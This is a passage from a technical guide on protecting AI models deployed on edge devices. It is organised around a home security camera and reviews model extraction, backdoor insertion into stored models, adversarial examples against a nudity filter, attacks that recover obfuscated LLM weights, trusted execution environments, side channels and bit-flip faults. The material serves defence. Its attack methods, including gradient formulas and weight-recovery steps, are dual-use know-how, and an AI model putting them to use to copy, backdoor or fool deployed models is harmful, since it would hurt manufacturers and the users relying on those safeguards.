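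The researchers tested NeuroDeX on 96 programs compiled from 12 models. It rebuilt the 88 programs without quantisation almost exactly. For the 8 quantised programs, it needed a small amount of training data, and the rebuilt models' first prediction was correct 72 per cent of the time on average. Quantisation therefore caused some difficulty, although eight programs are too few to show how much. The 12 models were all well-known designs, so a manufacturer's own unusual design might be harder to rebuild.

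An earlier decompiler, BTD, needed a separately trained recogniser for each version of the compiler. Li and colleagues found that 57.9 per cent of its training data for one compiler also appeared in its test data, which made its results look better than they were. When they separated the two sets, BTD performed poorly on compiler versions it had not been trained on. NeuroDeX does not need to know the version, so a manufacturer cannot rely on a compiler update to stop an attacker from decompiling the model.

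### What an attacker gains from a copy

A copied model saves a competitor the cost of buying or developing one. Sun and colleagues found that one face recognition supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for an offline licence. They estimated that developing a comparable model would cost $772,040. Most of that is for an assumed year of work by five engineers at $145,000 each, so the total depends heavily on the staffing assumption.

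The damage can also spread to other companies' customers. Sun's team found one encrypted model in 81 apps. The model performed liveness detection, which checks that a camera sees a live person and not a photograph. Anyone who copied it from the least protected of those apps could look for ways to fool all 81.

A copied model can help an attacker fool other people's devices, as Guyomard and colleagues at the company Skyld AI showed with SafetyCore, an Android system service that Google introduced in November 2024. The service checks pictures on the phone, so they do not have to go to a server. If it detects nudity, Google Messages blurs the picture and shows a warning. The researchers found the image classifier stored without encryption on one of their own phones, copied it and converted it with REOM. They then calculated small changes that made the classifier mistake three harmless pictures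 for explicit ones. When they sent the altered pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three.

The filter is meant to catch explicit pictures, so missing one is the more serious error. The researchers say that the same method makes the classifier miss them, but for ethical reasons they show no example. The claim is plausible because both attacks use the same weights and the same kind of calculation. They also claim that an attacker could "fully bypass the filtering capabilities" with any picture, which goes beyond their evidence of three pictures and one version of the software. They note that altered pictures may no longer fool the classifier when the model changes.

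Google could not have noticed the preparation, because the attacker can do all of it on a private computer and only the finished picture reaches the target.

Copying a model does not necessarily expose the people in its training data. Guyomard's team also tried model inversion on the SafetyCore classifier, but it failed. They suggest the pictures in each category were too varied to produce a recognisable typical example.

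### Changing a model after delivery

An attacker who can write to the device's storage can alter the model as well as copy it. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe DeepPayload, a 2021 attack that adds a backdoor to a finished model without training data or retraining. The attacker inserts extra operations that change the model's output when they detect a trigger in the input. In the example camera, these operations could set the score for "person" to zero whenever a certain jacket appears. The attack worked on the models of 54 of 116 real Android apps, and the inserted operations detected the trigger up to 93.5 per cent of the time.

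Ordinary tests would miss a backdoor added to the stored model, just as they miss one from poisoned training. But adding a backdoor after release changes the file on the device, so comparing it with the file the manufacturer released reveals the tampering. This comparison doesn't detect poisoned training because the released file already contains the backdoor.

The attacker can also change how the software prepares the model's inputs without altering the model itself. Before inference, an app usually resizes a picture and adjusts the range of its pixel values. In a 2023 study from the same review, researchers inserted code that altered this step in apps built with ML Kit, Google's toolkit for AI features. They succeeded in about 261 of 320 apps, or 82 per cent, and needed no knowledge of the models. A check that covers only the model file would not have detected the change.

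Both studies show that an attacker can modify an app, but altering it on their own phone does not affect other users. To harm other users, the attacker has to persuade them to install the altered version, perhaps from an unofficial app store, or gain high privileges on their devices.

The exception is an app whose result matters to someone other than the phone's owner. Sun's team found 872 apps with liveness detection, and more than 100 apps that used on-device models for banking or loans. A fraudster could disable the liveness check on their own phone and apply for a loan in another person's name. The bank should therefore repeat the check on its own server or require attestation, which proves what software the phone is running.

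### Which attacker each protection stops

Encryption stops someone who only copies files, provided that the key is not easy to find beside them. If every copy of an app contains the same key, one person who finds it can decrypt the model for everyone. With device-bound keys, each device has its own key inside its hardware, so a burglar who copies one camera's storage cannot read the model on a computer. But he can still try to read the memory of the camera he bought, and if he succeeds, he has the models used by all 10,000 cameras.

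This weakness affects the calculation in which encryption cost 20,000 dollars and reduced the chance of a 400,000-dollar theft from 10 to 4 per cent. If every thief also tries to copy the model from memory and succeeds as often as Sun's team did, in 62 per cent of cases, the chance of theft falls only to 6.2 per cent. Encryption then saves 15,200 dollars on average, less than it costs. If half of the thieves give up when they find an encrypted file and the rest succeed at the same rate, the chance falls to 3.1 per cent and the average saving is 27,600 dollars. The manufacturer therefore has to judge how skilled its likely thieves are. It should also consider the loading delay, since a chip that decrypts 500 megabytes a second needs three seconds to load the 1.5-gigabyte language model.

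Obfuscation makes a model harder to understand while leaving it usable. A simple form removes the names that describe a model's layers. Sun's team did not count this as protection, because a thief can run the model without understanding it. But obfuscation slows down someone who wants to modify the model or find its weaknesses.

A digital signature protects against tampering but not copying. The manufacturer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. The camera calculates the fingerprint again and uses a public key to check that it matches the signed one. Changing even a single weight changes the fingerprint, and the attacker cannot sign the new one without the secret key.

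The signature should also cover the code that prepares the pictures, the list of labels and the alert threshold, since an attacker can change the outcome by altering any of them. The camera should check the signature whenever it loads the model, because a check at installation misses later changes. An owner with full control can still remove the check from the software. Secure boot makes this harder by having the chip verify the first program it runs, which then verifies the next. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, secure boot is feasible even on microcontrollers.

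Federated learning complicates signature checks. Once a camera trains the vision model on its own pictures, the weights change and no longer match the manufacturer's signature. The camera can keep two copies, one for training and one for detecting people, and use only signed versions for detection. It can easily store a second copy of a 5-megabyte model.

A watermark helps the owner prove where a stolen model came from. One method is to train the model to give chosen answers to a secret set of unusual pictures. Suppose the manufacturer uses 20 pictures and randomly labels each "person", "animal" or "parcel". An unrelated model would match at least 18 of the labels less than once in four million trials, so a rival product that matches that many almost certainly contains a copy.

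Watermarks work only if the owner can query the suspected copy and the thief has not removed the mark by retraining the model. They can deter a competitor who would use the model in a public product, but not someone who steals it to study in private. Owners could also give each customer a different mark to identify who leaked a model. Sun's team found 60 cases in which different app companies shared a licence, including one licence used by 12 companies. *THEMIS* (2025) applies watermarking to models already running inside mobile apps, so their owners do not have to plan for it before release.

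Defences against copying through queries look for unusual patterns in the inputs or reduce the detail in the answers. For example, the camera could report only "person", without the score of 0.93. An earlier detection method checks whether successive queries deviate from the expected statistical distribution. *SODA* (2023) points out that this method relies on the device to isolate the model from its owner, and claims to stop extraction with or without access to the weights. However, if the camera works offline, the attacker controls any detector on it and can restart it, remove it or spread the queries over several cameras.

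| Protection | Copying the stored file | Reading memory | Repeated queries | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a shared key | Stops it until someone finds the key | No effect | No effect | Makes it harder |
| Encryption with device-bound keys | Stops use of the file elsewhere | No effect | No effect | Makes it harder |
| Obfuscation or compiling | Makes the copy harder to study | Makes the copy harder to study | No effect | Makes it harder |
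| Signature | No effect | No effect | No effect | Detects it if the check itself is safe |
| Watermark | Can prove it afterwards | Can prove it afterwards | Can prove it only if the substitute learns the mark | No effect |
| Query limits and less detailed answers | No effect | No effect | Slow it down | No effect |

For the example fleet, signatures should come first because they take little computation to check and protect customers as well as the manufacturer's investment. Device-bound encryption should come next if the likely thieves are not very skilled.

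### Obfuscated weights for language models

The defenses in the table are weakest against attackers who read memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide the decrypted weights from the device's owner, but it is usually too small and slow to run a whole language model. Researchers have therefore proposed having the TEE disguise the weights and pass them to the ordinary graphics processor, which does the heavy multiplication. The TEE then corrects the results.

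Suppose a small table of weights has the columns (0.2, 0.4) and (0.3, −0.1). The TEE multiplies the first column by 5 and the second by 10, then swaps them, so the graphics processor receives (3, −1) and (1, 2). For the input (1, 2), the processor calculates 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1 and 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The TEE swaps the results back and divides them by 5 and 10, which gives 1.0 and 0.1, the same results as with the original weights.

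Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that the disguises in seven published schemes all consist of four such operations. Two of them are scaling and reordering columns, as in the example. The others add a mask, a table of numbers that either changes only a few weights or follows a very simple pattern. Any combination of the four has the form

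(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *W* is the table of weights, *S* is the mask with few entries, *L* is the mask with a simple pattern, *D* scales the columns and Π reorders them. A completely random mask would hide the weights much better. But to correct the results, the TEE would have to multiply the input by the whole mask, which is as much work as it wanted to avoid.

The attack works because many proprietary models are fine-tuned versions of public ones, so their weights are similar. In the example, suppose the public model's columns are (0.21, 0.39) and (0.29, −0.12). The second number in the disguised column (1, 2) is twice the first, so the column fits the first public column far better than the second. The attacker can then shrink it to the length of that public column and get about (0.198, 0.396), close to the secret (0.2, 0.4). Real columns have hundreds of entries, which makes the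 matches much more reliable.

Masks make the matching harder, and some schemes also change their disguise regularly to stop an attacker from accumulating information about it. But an attacker who compares four disguised versions of the same weights can separate the simple mask from the values it covers. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the recovered model on a set of labelled examples at most 1 per cent of the size of the original training set.

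Zhou's team tested five published disguises and the general form on ten combinations of model and task. The copies averaged about 90 per cent accuracy for each disguise. An attacker with the undisguised weights would have reached 91.1 per cent, while fine-tuning the public model on the same examples gave 62.5 per cent. The disguises therefore protected almost none of what the owner had added to the public model.

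The results cover only classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, so they do not show how well a copy would write text. The largest model tested had 1.54 billion weights, about half as many as the camera's language model, and the accuracy figures come from single runs. The attacker must also know which public model the secret one was derived from, so a supplier that trained its model from scratch and never published it would not be exposed in the same way.

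Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and also mixes rows. Its overhead was similar to that of earlier schemes, and copies made by the same attack were on average no more accurate than the fine-tuned public model. But the researchers did not adapt the attack to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. An attack designed for it may do better, as attacks designed for Krum and the trimmed mean did. Until someone has tried one, the supplier of the camera's language model should assume that a skilled owner can recover any weights that leave the TEE, even if they are disguised.

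## Isolating the computation and resisting physical attacks

A device's operating system cannot access model weights that stay inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Many phones already have a TEE for small tasks such as protecting encryption keys, and most of the research is about fitting AI models into it as well.

### Two worlds on one chip

Arm TrustZone is the most widely used TEE on edge devices. It divides the processor's work into a normal world, which runs the usual operating system and apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system and a few trusted applications. A program called the monitor switches between them. A circuit on the chip prevents software in the normal world from accessing secure memory. It also blocks components that read memory directly, such as an unauthorised accelerator.

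In the example camera, a trusted application could decrypt the vision model inside secure memory, accept a picture from the normal world and return only the label. An owner who had taken over the normal operating system could still submit as many pictures as they liked but could not read the weights.

The model's owner still has to trust a good deal of hardware and software. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists the chip, the monitor, the secure operating system, the inference software and the accelerator's driver. A flaw in any of them could expose the model, so designers try to keep the trusted code short. The prototype's secure operating system has 17,000 lines of code. The accelerator's ordinary driver and the parts of Linux it relies on would have added more than 60,000.

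Flaws in the secure world are especially serious because it can also read the normal world's memory. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, note that TrustZone has suffered high-impact attacks and that manufacturers therefore restrict what runs in its secure world, often ruling out use of the graphics processor. The camera's owner also has to let a program they cannot inspect run on their device.

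Before a supplier sends a model to a camera, it needs evidence that the camera has a genuine TEE running the right software. Attestation provides this evidence. Abdollahi and colleagues describe the steps for Arm's newer Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA), which runs protected software in isolated virtual machines called realms:

1. The device downloads a realm's software from a verifier that both the supplier and the owner trust.
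2. The device creates the realm, and from then on its ordinary software can no longer put anything into the realm's memory.
3. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the supplier.
4. The chip's firmware produces a report that identifies the realm's initial contents and the firmware itself, and the realm forwards it.
5. The supplier checks the report and sends the model only if it trusts what it finds.

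The supplier should also ask for a fresh random number in each report, so that an attacker cannot resend an old report. The report describes only the realm's initial contents, so it does not reveal whether someone has exploited a flaw since then. It also does not show that the model is harmless, since a realm can faithfully run a model with a backdoor.

### Fitting a model into secure memory

The HiKey 960, a development board similar to a phone, reserves about 16 megabytes of secure memory, of which 14 are available to trusted applications. OP-TEE, a common secure operating system, may reserve 32 megabytes on other devices. The camera's 5-megabyte vision model would fit into 14 megabytes and leave 9 for the inference software and intermediate results. The 1.5-gigabyte language model would not fit, because it is more than 100 times larger than the 14 megabytes available.

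A model that fits may still run too slowly, because the secure world usually has no access to an accelerator. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running a whole model inside a TEE. At that rate, a camera that normally needs a twentieth of a second per picture would need two and a half seconds, long enough for a burglar to walk past.

### Keeping only part of the model inside

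*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) puts only a model's last layers into the secure world, mainly to stop membership inference, because those layers hold the most information about individual training examples. On the HiKey board, protecting the last layer increased the processor time for an inference by about 3 per cent. Protecting as many layers as would fit made a single inference take up to ten times as much processor time. Most of that time went into starting the trusted application, and later inferences added nothing further. The "up to 10%" overhead in the paper's abstract refers to training.

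*ShadowNet* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sends most of an image model's multiplications to a processor outside the TEE, using a disguise like those already described for language models. It turns a weight *w* into *λw* + *f*, where *λ* and *f* are random. If *w* is 0.2, *λ* is 5 and *f* is 3, the outside processor receives the weight 4. For an input of 2, it calculates 8, of which the mask *f* contributes 6. The TEE subtracts 6 and divides by 5, which gives 0.4, the same as 0.2 × 2. Because the outside processor also calculates the masks' contributions, ShadowNet adds filters to each layer, such as 76 instead of 64, to make the original weights harder to find.

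ShadowNet increased inference time by 61 to 221 per cent on four image models, and it slowed a demonstration from six pictures a second to two and a half. Using the graphics processor helped little, because the work kept switching between it and the TEE, and it made one of the models slower. ShadowNet also does not support quantised models, since the disguised numbers easily exceed the range of 8 bits. The example camera stores its vision model at 8 bits, so it could not use ShadowNet in this form.

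Both designs are also vulnerable to an attacker who has the public model from which the protected model was fine-tuned. The attacker takes the layers left outside the TEE, which fine-tuning has also changed, fills in the missing parts from the public model and trains the result on a few of the protected model's answers. Li and colleagues tried this attack against five designs, using five image models and four datasets, and limited the attacker to queries amounting to less than 1 per cent of the training data.

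The table shows the accuracy of the attacker's copy of one model that sorts pictures into 100 categories, and how the copies compared on average with those made from a fully shielded model.

| Protection | Accuracy of the copy, one model | Average over 20 cases, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 4.57 times |
| ShadowNet | 79% | 4.56 times |
| DarkneTZ | 70% | 4.27 times |
| TEESlice | 11% | 1.32 times |
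| Whole model in the TEE | 15% | 1 |

The attack recovered 95 per cent of ShadowNet's disguised weights. Sun and colleagues had proved that someone who sees only the disguised weights cannot tell which of many candidates is correct. The proof does not cover an attacker who also has the public model, which makes some candidates far more likely than others. Mo and colleagues had reported that hiding one layer with DarkneTZ reduced membership inference to guesswork, but Li and colleagues' attack was right about 64 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

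Moving more layers into the TEE would strengthen a design that protects the last layers, but the TEE would have to run 83 per cent of the calculations, on average, to make an attacker's copies as poor as those from a fully shielded model.

Li and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts before training. The public model stays fixed, and only small added slices are trained on the private data. The TEE runs these slices and a few light operations, which together average about 3 per cent of the calculations. The rest of the model is public, so an attacker could download it anyway.

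The TEE also hides the data it sends to the accelerator. If a public weight is 3 and the private input is 7, the TEE adds a random number, such as 20, to the input and sends 27. The accelerator multiplies this by the weight and returns 81. The TEE then subtracts 60, the product of 3 and 20, which it computed in advance, and gets 21. It can also test the accelerator's results with a quick random check.

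Language models complicate this, because they multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Hiding *q* and *k* with random numbers *r* and *s* gives

(*q* + *r*)(*k* + *s*) = *qk* + *qs* + *rk* + *rs*.

Only *rs* can be computed in advance, and computing *qs* and *rk* takes at least as much computation as the original multiplication. TEESlice therefore replaces some of these operations with a simpler kind. Because the simpler kind is less accurate, TEESlice adjusts the number of replacements during training.

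For a language model, the private slices can be LoRA tables. If the camera's supplier added 200 pairs of tables with 48,000 numbers per pair, they would take up about 19 megabytes at 16 bits per number. That is slightly more than the HiKey board offers, although TEESlice also removes the least useful slices, which would reduce the total. The method is the most convincing of the partitioned designs, but it does not quite provide the full protection claimed in the paper's abstract. Copies of one model reached 36 per cent accuracy, compared with 20 per cent under full shielding. The method also needs a public model to build on, so a supplier that trained a secret model from scratch cannot use it.

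### Giving the TEE an accelerator

TZ-LLM keeps the whole language model inside TrustZone and lets the secure world temporarily use the device's neural processor, an AI accelerator. Wang and colleagues first measured a simple version without the neural processor, in which a model with 8 billion weights took almost 12 seconds to start and another 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens (words or word fragments).

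The first obstacle is memory, because permanently reserving 8 gigabytes would leave too little for a phone's other apps. TZ-LLM therefore enlarges the secure memory when someone uses the model and shrinks it afterwards. Loading and decrypting the weights takes time, but the model uses them in a known order, so the system can load one layer while it decrypts another and calculates with a third.

Before the neural processor can read secure memory, the secure world takes over the processor's controls and waits for any running job to finish. This order prevents a job that an attacker had already started from copying the weights. Most of the driver stays in the normal world, and only about 1,000 lines have to run in the secure world.

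Wang and colleagues tested models of 1.0 to 7.9 gigabytes on a board with 16 gigabytes of memory. The first token of an answer took 5 to 28 per cent longer on average than on an unprotected system that also loads its model from storage, and later tokens came 1 to 5 per cent more slowly. In short conversations, the first token had a much larger overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times when compared with a model that stays loaded. Other apps slowed by up to 6.7 per cent while the model was processing its prompt.

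The board's solid-state drive read about 2 gigabytes a second. If the camera's storage reads 200 megabytes a second, loading the language model takes seven and a half seconds, which is too long to wait after saying "stop recording until six". The manufacturer could instead keep the model in secure memory, which is easier to accept on a camera than on a phone because a camera has few other apps that need the space.

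CCA could remove some of this effort, since a realm's memory is much easier to enlarge. Abdollahi and colleagues ran a 1.2-gigabyte language model in a 2-gigabyte realm and found an overhead of at most 22 per cent across eight models. They describe these figures as preliminary. No chip with CCA existed when they did the work in April 2025, so they counted instructions on Arm's simulator, which does not reproduce memory delays accurately. In 2026, Wang and colleagues wrote that mobile devices still lacked hardware for confidential virtual machines.

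Results from desktop computers are an even weaker guide. *SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) split a small language model between a graphics card and SGX, Intel's TEE. The split model took about twice as long to run as it did on the graphics card alone, but was 4.7 times faster than when it ran entirely in the TEE. The model had only four layers, and the card was a powerful RTX 4090. Intel has also deprecated SGX on consumer devices.

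| Design | Tested by | What runs inside the TEE | Measured cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | Mo and colleagues | Last layers | About 3% more processor time for one layer | Exposed layers help an attacker copy the model |
| ShadowNet | Sun and colleagues | Light operations and corrections | 61–221% more time | Attackers can undo the disguise |
| TEESlice | Li and colleagues | Private slices and light operations | About 3% of calculations in the TEE | Needs a public model |
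| TZ-LLM | Wang and colleagues | Whole language model, with neural processor | 5–28% longer to the first token | Needs a driver adapted to each accelerator |
| CCA realm | Abdollahi and colleagues | Whole model | Up to 22% more instructions | Simulated only |

### The conversation in working memory

A language model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token. This key-value cache can be large. In a model with 28 layers that stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token in each layer, the cache takes up about 115 kilobytes per token, or about 230 megabytes for a conversation of 2,000 tokens.

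The cache can also reveal the conversation. In many language models, a key in the first layer depends only on the token and its position. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the key for every token in the model's vocabulary and compare the results with the keys in the cache to identify the tokens. A malicious app with high privileges could do this on a household's camera, using weights copied from another camera of the same type.

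TZ-LLM keeps the cache in secure memory, releases it after each answer and clears sensitive data before returning the memory to the normal world. But Wang and colleagues designed the system to prevent model theft. An ordinary app still passes the prompt to the secure world and receives the answer, so a compromised operating system can read both without accessing the cache. Designs that disguise only the weights protect conversations even less. In the design Zhou and colleagues analyse, the processor outside the TEE receives the layers' inputs and also does the multiplications between tokens.

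The secure world would also have to control the microphone to keep a spoken command private from the camera's operating system. Mo and colleagues point out that TrustZone permits this. The trusted application could then encrypt its descriptions for the owner's phone before they leave secure memory. On a camera without these features, the manufacturer can at least program the software to clear the cache after each command and never write it to storage.

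### Reading secrets from power, time and radiation

A TEE blocks direct access to memory, but calculations inside it still use power and take time. Suppose a chip multiplies a secret weight by inputs an attacker chooses, and uses slightly more power when the result contains more binary ones. The attacker knows the weight is either 3 or 5 and tries three inputs.

| Input | Ones in the result if the weight is 3 | Ones in the result if the weight is 5 |
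|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (binary 11) | 2 (binary 101) |
| 3 | 2 (binary 1001) | 4 (binary 1111) |
| 5 | 4 (binary 1111) | 3 (binary 11001) |

If the power is low for the first two inputs and high for the third, the weight is 3. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker repeats them many times and chooses the weight whose predicted power fits them best. The vision model has 5 million weights, and the attacker would have to separate each one's signal from the signals of everything else the chip is doing.

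Recovering the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers) is much easier because a whole layer leaves a visible pattern. In a cache-timing attack, a program fills the cache, a small, fast memory that it shares with the model's software, then waits and times how long it takes to read its own data back. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the model has used. An attack called Cache Telepathy used such patterns to reduce the possible architectures of one image classifier from more than a trillion to 16.

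Profiling attacks on graphics processors recover a neural network's architecture from performance counters, which exist to help programmers speed up their software. Reported recovery rates range from 97 to 100 per cent. TPUXtract, an attack published in 2024, used the electromagnetic radiation of Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices, to recover layer settings such as type and number of filters. Its reported accuracy was 99.91 per cent. The attacker needs a probe close to the chip and works through the network one layer at a time, comparing each layer's signal with recordings of candidates.

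None of these three results includes the weights, so the attacker would still have to train the recovered architecture. If the camera's vision model uses a published architecture, the attacker learns little by recovering it. Knowing the architecture matters more when the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because it helps the attacker identify the public model and then attack a partitioned design.

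TZ-LLM reveals the size of each block of weights and the duration of each secure job to the normal world. Wang and colleagues argue that this may expose the model's structure but not its weights, and they knew of no public report of a side-channel attack that had recovered an on-device language model's weights. Loading dummy data and running dummy calculations could hide the structure, but would take extra time and energy.

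The absence of reports of such attacks is limited reassurance, because few people have tested the protected systems this way. The studies of TZ-LLM, ShadowNet, TEESlice and CCA all exclude side channels, and the DarkneTZ study assumes that the TEE keeps its contents secret. Their results therefore cover attacks by an owner with full control of the software, but not attacks by a person with laboratory equipment.

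### What one flipped bit can do

Fault injection changes a value instead of reading it. An attacker can briefly lower a chip's supply voltage to make it skip an instruction, or disturb its memory to flip a stored bit.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on how the device stores the weight. In the usual 16-bit floating-point format, flipping one particular bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which can overwhelm everything else in its layer. Quantisation limits the damage. Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight stored as 3 changes it to −125. With a rounding step of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25, which is still a large error but a far smaller one.

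Quantised models are still vulnerable to an attacker who carefully chooses which bits to flip. In 2019, Rakin, He and Fan used gradients to find the most damaging bits in an 8-bit image classifier. Flipping 13 of its 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from about 70 to 0.1 per cent, while flipping 100 at random lowered it by less than 1 percentage point. Random faults from heat or ageing are therefore much less dangerous than a targeted attack. The search requires the weights, so copying the model makes this attack easier too.

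Flipping a bit outside the model can also disable the camera's alerts. If the camera stores its alert threshold of 0.6 as a 32-bit floating-point number, one flip can raise it to about 2 × 10³⁸, and the alerts stop because no score will exceed the threshold.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt a device's memory without opening the device. Rowhammer attacks read certain rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, and Drammer showed in 2016 that this could work on Android phones. GPUHammer, published in 2025, flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, and one flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This shows that a program sharing the hardware can sometimes damage a model without permission to write to it. However, the A6000 is a workstation card, and the neural processor in a camera may not have the same weakness.

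### What hardware countermeasures cost

Masking protects against power measurements. For each calculation, the chip splits a weight *w* into a random number *r* and the remainder *w* − *r*, multiplies the input by each part and keeps the results separate for as long as possible. The power used for each part then depends on a number that changes every time. Masking at least doubles the number of multiplications and needs a constant supply of random numbers. A camera that has to analyse 20 pictures a second may be fast enough to mask the code that handles keys, but not the whole vision model.

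Memory encryption protects data in the memory chips from someone who removes them or taps their connections. TrustZone does not require it, and Wang and colleagues leave defense against this attack to future hardware. Encryption does not prevent faults, but it makes their effects harder to control. In a common scheme, flipping one encrypted bit scrambles a 16-byte block, which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights, so the attacker can still do damage but can no longer choose the new values.

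Error-correcting memory commonly stores 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three or more flips in the same group may still escape detection. For the 1.5-gigabyte language model, the check bits would take up about 190 megabytes. On the card in the GPUHammer tests, built-in error correction used 6.25 per cent of the memory and slowed AI inference by up to 10 per cent.

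Secure boot adds little overhead while the device is running, because the chip checks its software only at start-up. For the same reason, it cannot detect a bit that flips an hour later. The camera could periodically recalculate the fingerprint of the loaded model. At 100 megabytes a second, this takes a twentieth of a second for the vision model and 15 seconds for the language model. A voltage fault could also make the chip skip the start-up check. Designers can repeat that check and add a detector that resets the chip when the voltage drops.

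### Microcontrollers and mixed fleets

The smallest devices can support only some of these defences. According to Tsiatsikas and colleagues, a survey by Huckelberry and colleagues found masking and obfuscation too demanding for microcontrollers, as it did standard internet encryption. The survey considered secure boot and hardware locks on the chip's memory practical. Some locks stop a person who connects a programming cable from reading the stored code and model, and others prevent overwriting. The survey also lists error correction and voltage detectors among the hardware defences.

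The conclusion about internet encryption seems too broad, since many larger microcontrollers have dedicated circuits for it. But the overhead of masking grows with the number of calculations, and inference consists almost entirely of calculations. For a bearing sensor with a small model, the manufacturer would do better to lock the memory, sign the software and assume that a determined laboratory can copy the model.

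The problem of mixed hardware that Wingarz and colleagues describe is especially acute for TEEs. Researchers tested their TEE designs on the HiKey board, Intel processors, a Rockchip board and a simulator, so the overheads are not directly comparable and may not carry over to other devices. Wang and colleagues examined an open-source driver for Qualcomm's neural processors and concluded that they could split it in the same way, but built only the Rockchip version. A manufacturer with several camera models may need to repeat this work for each chip.

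Attestation makes a mixed fleet easier to manage because the manufacturer can verify each device's security features before deciding what to send it. A camera with enough secure memory and a protected neural processor could receive the supplier's language model, while an older camera could use a public model that doesn't need to be kept secret.

Physical resilience also depends on how much an attacker gains by breaking into one camera. An attacker gains far less from a key that differs between cameras than from a model they all share. The manufacturer should therefore spend its hardware budget on the keys that protect updates and footage before it tries to protect every weight. Each camera can also regularly run its model on a few stored pictures with known answers. If the answers change, the camera can restart, reload the signed model, and send an alert at any movement until the model is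 running again.

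## Testing and hardening the device against manipulated inputs

A camera with a signed model and secure hardware can still fail to detect a burglar, because the burglar controls part of what the camera records. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong output, even though nobody has tampered with the model. The alteration can be a faint change to every pixel, a printed pattern or a beam of light.

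### How small changes add up

A linear model with 1,000 inputs shows why faint changes can work. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and reports a person if the total is above zero. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.1. The attacker changes every input by 0.01, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative, so that every change lowers the score. Together they lower it by

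1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.

The picture's score drops from 0.8 to −0.2, and the detector no longer detects the person. Changes of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.03. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). A colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels has more than 900,000 inputs, so an even smaller change to each can have the same effect.

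Deep models are not linear, but they behave almost linearly over small changes, and the gradient takes the place of the weights. The one-step method from the same paper is

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*)),

where *L* is the model's error on picture *x* with the right label *y*, and *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign is +1 where brightening a pixel increases the error and −1 where darkening it does.

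The iterated method takes smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + *α* × sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*))).

The clip function keeps each pixel within *ε* of its original value. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) compared the one-step and iterated attacks in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allowing changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Their large image classifier was right 95.2 per cent of the time on ordinary pictures, 32.7 per cent after the one-step attack and 3.5 per cent after the iterated one.

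### Attacks without the weights

Both methods need the weights, which an attacker can often copy from a device. An attacker without the weights can prepare the picture on a substitute model and hope it also fools the target. These transfer attacks often succeed because models trained for the same task learn similar patterns. They work better when the attacker knows which model the target was built from. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a 2021 study that matched app models to public ones on TensorFlow Hub, a model library. In all ten apps tested, attacks prepared on the matching public model succeeded more than three times as often as blind attacks.

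A query attack instead changes the input repeatedly and keeps the changes that help. GenDroid, a 2023 method in the same review, succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 77 queries on average, while older methods needed more than 1,000. It was tested against Drebin, which detects malicious Android apps, so the query count may not apply to pictures. But someone who can feed pictures straight into their own camera could make 77 queries in about four seconds.

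Hiding the model's scores does not prevent query attacks. Shafique and colleagues describe FaDec, an attack that needs only the final label. It estimates where the model's output switches from one label to another, then searches for the smallest change to the input that crosses this boundary.

### Patches, light and false signals

A burglar outside the house cannot edit the camera's pixels and has to change the scene it films instead. A faint pattern rarely survives printing, distance and changing light. Attackers therefore use a patch, which covers a small area but can change that area completely. They optimise the patch over many simulated angles, distances and lighting conditions so that it works in most of them.

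*Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a patch designed to hide the person holding it from automated detection. When the researchers digitally inserted the patch into photographs, a common detector found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. They also filmed people holding a printed version, but did not measure its success rate in the same way. The digital result therefore shows the camera manufacturer that such patches are a risk, but it can't be used to estimate how often a patterned jacket would work at a front door.

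Light can have a similar effect and leaves no physical trace. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected images of people and road signs, some for only a fraction of a second. Two commercial driver-assistance systems treated them as real. Other researchers have disrupted sign recognition with shadows, or with infrared laser light that people cannot see.

Attackers can also deceive sensors other than cameras. Kurshan and colleagues list false satellite-navigation signals and attacks that deceive lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Light Commands* that a laser beam whose brightness follows the sound of a voice makes many small microphones register speech. The attack worked at distances of up to 110 metres. An intruder outside a closed window might thus silently tell the example camera to stop recording.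 The manufacturer can prevent this by requiring the owner to confirm on their phone any command that reduces protection.

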